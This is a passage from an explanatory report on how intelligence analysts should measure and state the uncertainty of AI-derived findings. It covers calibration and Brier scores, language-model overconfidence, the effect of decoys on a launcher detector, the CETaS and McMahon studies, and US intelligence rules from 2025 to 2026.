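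Brier score = (1/n) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²]

Each p is a stated probability, and each o is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. The score ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). In this invented example, a model gives the probability that each of ten vehicles is a launcher, and someone later inspects them all.

| Stated probability | Was it a launcher? | Vehicles | Squared error for each | Total |
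|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | No | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 2 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 | No | 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The errors add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Someone who said 50 percent for every vehicle would have scored 0.25, only slightly worse.

The expected calibration error looks at calibration alone. It groups predictions with similar probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share that came true, and weights each gap by the size of the group. Four of the five vehicles at 0.9 were launchers, and two of the five at 0.2:

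(5/10) × |0.9 − 0.8| + (5/10) × |0.2 − 0.4| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

The stated probabilities were therefore off by 15 percentage points on average. This figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. If all ten go into one group, the average probability is 0.55 and the share that came true is 0.6, so the error falls to 5 percentage points. It falls because the model's probabilities were too high for some vehicles and too low for others, and these errors partly cancel out.

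A model can be well calibrated without being useful. Six of the ten vehicles were launchers, so a model that assigned every vehicle a 60 percent chance of being a launcher would have had a calibration error of zero without distinguishing launchers from trucks. Its Brier score would have been 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model tells the two apart. A service should check both calibration error and the Brier score.

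Checking calibration also takes many more than ten predictions. A perfectly calibrated model would get at least one of five 90 percent claims wrong 41 percent of the time. With 100 such claims, the share that comes true has a standard error of three percentage points, small enough to detect a model that is right only 75 percent of the time. Intelligence services may struggle to check 100 claims, because they often never learn whether a claim was true.

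### How well language models state their own uncertainty

A language model can express its certainty through the probabilities it assigns to possible answers or by writing a percentage, and the two can differ. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared GPT-4's answer probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The calibration error rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after further training turned the model into an assistant. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that such assistants' written percentages were usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities.

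In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked several models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Most figures were between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of five, and the models were generally overconfident. The researchers suggest that the models were imitating the way people talk about certainty.

The errors were much larger on difficult questions. Every model that Phan and colleagues (2025) tested on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, had a calibration error above 70 percent. The test exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had selected questions that leading models got wrong. But an analyst's questions may also be unusually hard, since easy ones can be answered without an intelligence service.

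These results concern models from 2023 to early 2025, so they don't show how well current models do. A service has to test the model it uses on questions like the ones it handles. The test should include subjects with few reliable sources, where copies of one false article can make a model look certain.

### What decoys do to a detection

Suppose that one in ten woods of a certain kind hides a launcher. The detector finds 90 percent of launchers, which is its hit rate, and raises a false alarm at 5 percent of the woods without one. As with SKYNET's couriers, the value of a detection depends on the base rate, here 10 percent:

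probability of a launcher after a detection = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 67 percent

The opponent then sets out inflatable launchers, and false alarms rise to 30 percent:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25 percent

In 1,000 such woods, the detector still finds 90 of the 100 real launchers, but the false alarms increase from 45 to 270. When the detector reports a launcher, the chance that one is there has dropped from "likely" to "unlikely" in Directive 203's terms, though the picture and the score of 0.93 may be the same. An official could still truthfully say that the model finds 90 percent of launchers. A detection is more likely to be right than wrong only while the false alarm rate stays below 10 percent.

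Analysts seldom know whether an opponent is using decoys. If they think it is as likely as not, the average false alarm rate is 17.5 percent, and the probability that a detection is a launcher is 36 percent. This is well below 46 percent, the midpoint between the probabilities without decoys (67 percent) and with them (25 percent), because detections are much more common when the opponent uses decoys. A detection therefore raises the probability of decoys from 50 to 73 percent, which gives the 25 percent figure more weight.

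Before the decoys appeared, an analyst who gave each detection a 67 percent chance of being right would have been perfectly calibrated. That calibration depended on the opponent's behaviour as well as on the model. A weather forecaster can rely on past frequencies to some extent because the weather doesn't respond to the forecast, but an opponent can change its behaviour on purpose and can wait for a crisis to do so. A good peacetime record may even help the opponent, because it makes commanders more willing to believe the next detection.

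A service can build its own decoys and measure how often they fool the model. The result applies only to those decoys, and the opponent may have better ones. Analysts should therefore calculate the probability for several false alarm rates and state which one they assumed.

### The CETaS and McMahon studies

Hughes and colleagues examined how intelligence from AI should reach ministers and senior officials. Their study, for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. In a separate exercise, 16 senior officials worked through a simulated election-security crisis with invented results from a plausible classification system.

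The officials examined the AI's results much more critically than they would have other intelligence. They thought such results could justify further investigation but not, on their own, a high-stakes decision. A minority wanted to know how the developers had trained and tested the models. Participants with technical knowledge led the conversation, which left the others out of parts of it. One said afterwards that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

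Most of the study's participants thought a final report usually needed to say little more than that AI had contributed, because the analyst is responsible for taking the AI's error rates into account. The study suggests that analysts should condense the technical details into two ratings, one for a model's accuracy and one for its historical consistency. They would then combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would influence which yardstick term they choose and how they state their analytic confidence.

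This would spare ministers a lot of calculation, but both ratings describe past performance. A detector that was accurate and consistent until the opponent bought decoys would still rate well. The study excluded attacks on AI systems, so deception needs a separate assessment.

The researchers make six proposals. PHIA would issue guidance on standard terms for AI's limitations and on when a report should mention AI. Reports would be written so that non-specialists can understand them, with technical detail on request. The British intelligence assessment academy would review analysts' training needs, and decision-makers would receive basic training in AI. Experts would offer short briefings just before high-stakes meetings. A formal programme would accredit AI systems that met minimum requirements for security, robustness and transparency. The evidence for these proposals comes from a small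 group, and the researchers acknowledge that officials may behave differently when watched.

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), McMahon, a senior American intelligence analyst, asked what Directive 203 would require of a generative AI tool. McMahon considered two of the directive's nine analytic standards: separating information from assumptions and judgments, and weighing alternative explanations.

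One of his examples is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that summarised this as "evasive" driving would turn an observation into a judgment. It should list what the team saw, cite the report, and give a source for the idea that such driving suggests an attempt to avoid surveillance. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusion. It would also have to offer a plausible alternative and explain why the evidence for it was weaker.

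McMahon reports no test of whether any tool can do this, and he did not examine the standard on uncertainty. He proposes adding a paragraph to Directive 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgment and to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He deliberately limits the paragraph to analysts' judgments and leaves out the large volumes of data that machine learning may have processed earlier. An analyst could therefore follow it without asking how the launcher detector performs against decoys.

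### Official rules of 2025 and 2026

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) sets general rules for American intelligence agencies' use of AI. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. They must also list each model in a register, track its provenance, audit it and test it repeatedly for unexpected changes in performance. Staff remain responsible for conclusions they reach with AI and must be able to reject its findings.

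Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public tools that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. So an analyst who asks a free chatbot who shelled a village may have no duty under the directive to label the answer. A separate ODNI standard from December 2024 covers how analysts should cite public and commercial information, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. Neither Directive 203 nor Directive 505 explains how to convert a model's score into a likelihood.

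A December 2025 law requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate how its AI performs. The qualities listed in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025) include efficacy, fairness and trustworthiness, but not calibration. U.S. Congress (2025) also lists sections of the law on an annual survey of analytic objectivity and annual training in analytic standards. Directive 203 now requires the training.

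In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum on which Directive 505 had based its risk management. It doesn't mention Directive 505, so it is unclear how much of the directive's risk management still applies. It ordered a new policy on AI governance within 90 days and standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by early October. Officials may keep the methods classified.

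The memorandum distinguishes reliability (performing as required under given conditions) from robustness (maintaining performance under varied conditions, including unintended ones). A peacetime calibration test measures the launcher detector's reliability, while a test with decoys measures its robustness.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill from May, would write Directive 203's standards into law. Reports that combine several types of intelligence would need a section explaining their sources, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives. Reports under 300 words and those for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July, according to Vance's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026).

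The Senate bill would also require labels on AI outputs that contribute to intelligence for lethal targeting. Each label would name the model, its task and someone who could answer questions, and it would have to stay visible to everyone who later handled the data. The label wouldn't have to include an error rate or the age of the underlying information, so it might not reveal an outdated entry like the one for the school in Minab.

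### A model statement

The invented statement below uses the figures from the decoy example. It puts the likelihood and the confidence rating first and gives the range in brackets.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | The object in the wood is unlikely (20–45%) to be a working missile launcher. Our estimate is 36%. |
| Analytic confidence | Low. The judgment rests on one picture and an assumption about decoys. |
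| Main assumptions | One in ten similar woods hides a launcher, and the unit is as likely as not to be using decoys. The estimate would be 67% if we knew it had none and 25% if we knew it was using them. |
| Data age | The satellite took the picture at 06:40 on 3 March, 26 hours before this report. Nobody has observed the wood from the ground for 11 months. |
| Provenance | The picture came directly from a commercial satellite company. A model marked the object, and an analyst could not tell whether it was real. The model learned from two archives, one of which has no record of changes to its labels. |
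| Test conditions | In October, in clear weather and without decoys, the model found 90% of launchers and raised false alarms at 5% of woods without one. With our own inflatable launchers, false alarms rose to 30%. |
| What would change the judgment | A radar image of the wood. A strong echo from the object would raise the estimate to 91%, and no echo would lower it to 6%. |

The radar figures assume that radar detects 90 percent of launchers and gives a false echo at 5 percent of woods without a launcher, whether or not there is a decoy. An opponent could make that assumption false by fitting the decoys with metal reflectors. If someone later finds out what was in the wood, the service can also check the statement by including the 36 percent estimate in a Brier score.

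A minister with twenty reports to read before a meeting may not read past the second row. Hughes and colleagues describe decision-makers as short of time and expected to accept confidence ratings at face value. One participant thought a report had gone wrong if it required "any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader". Commanders reportedly bypassed much simpler warnings before the Minab strike. The Senate bill's drafters exempted the President's Daily Brief, which suggests that they also doubted that the busiest reader needed a full explanation.

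The objection is a good reason to put the conclusion in the first two rows, which already take account of the decoys. The other rows are mainly for people with more time, such as the minister's advisers, the officer who decides where to send the radar satellite and the analyst who reviews the judgment next month. Writing them also forces the analyst to look for the answers and notice any gaps, such as an unknown data age, before the report goes out.

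This need not take much work, because a service can write the model's provenance and test conditions once and reuse them until it changes or retests the model. But analysts might also copy the other rows from the last report. A reviewer could catch this by checking a random sample against the original pictures and test records.

A service shouldn't depend on someone reading the table before it decides to strike. It could bar a strike while analytic confidence is low or the data are older than a set limit, and require a new picture or data from a second sensor first. This rule would sometimes let a real launcher drive away during the wait.
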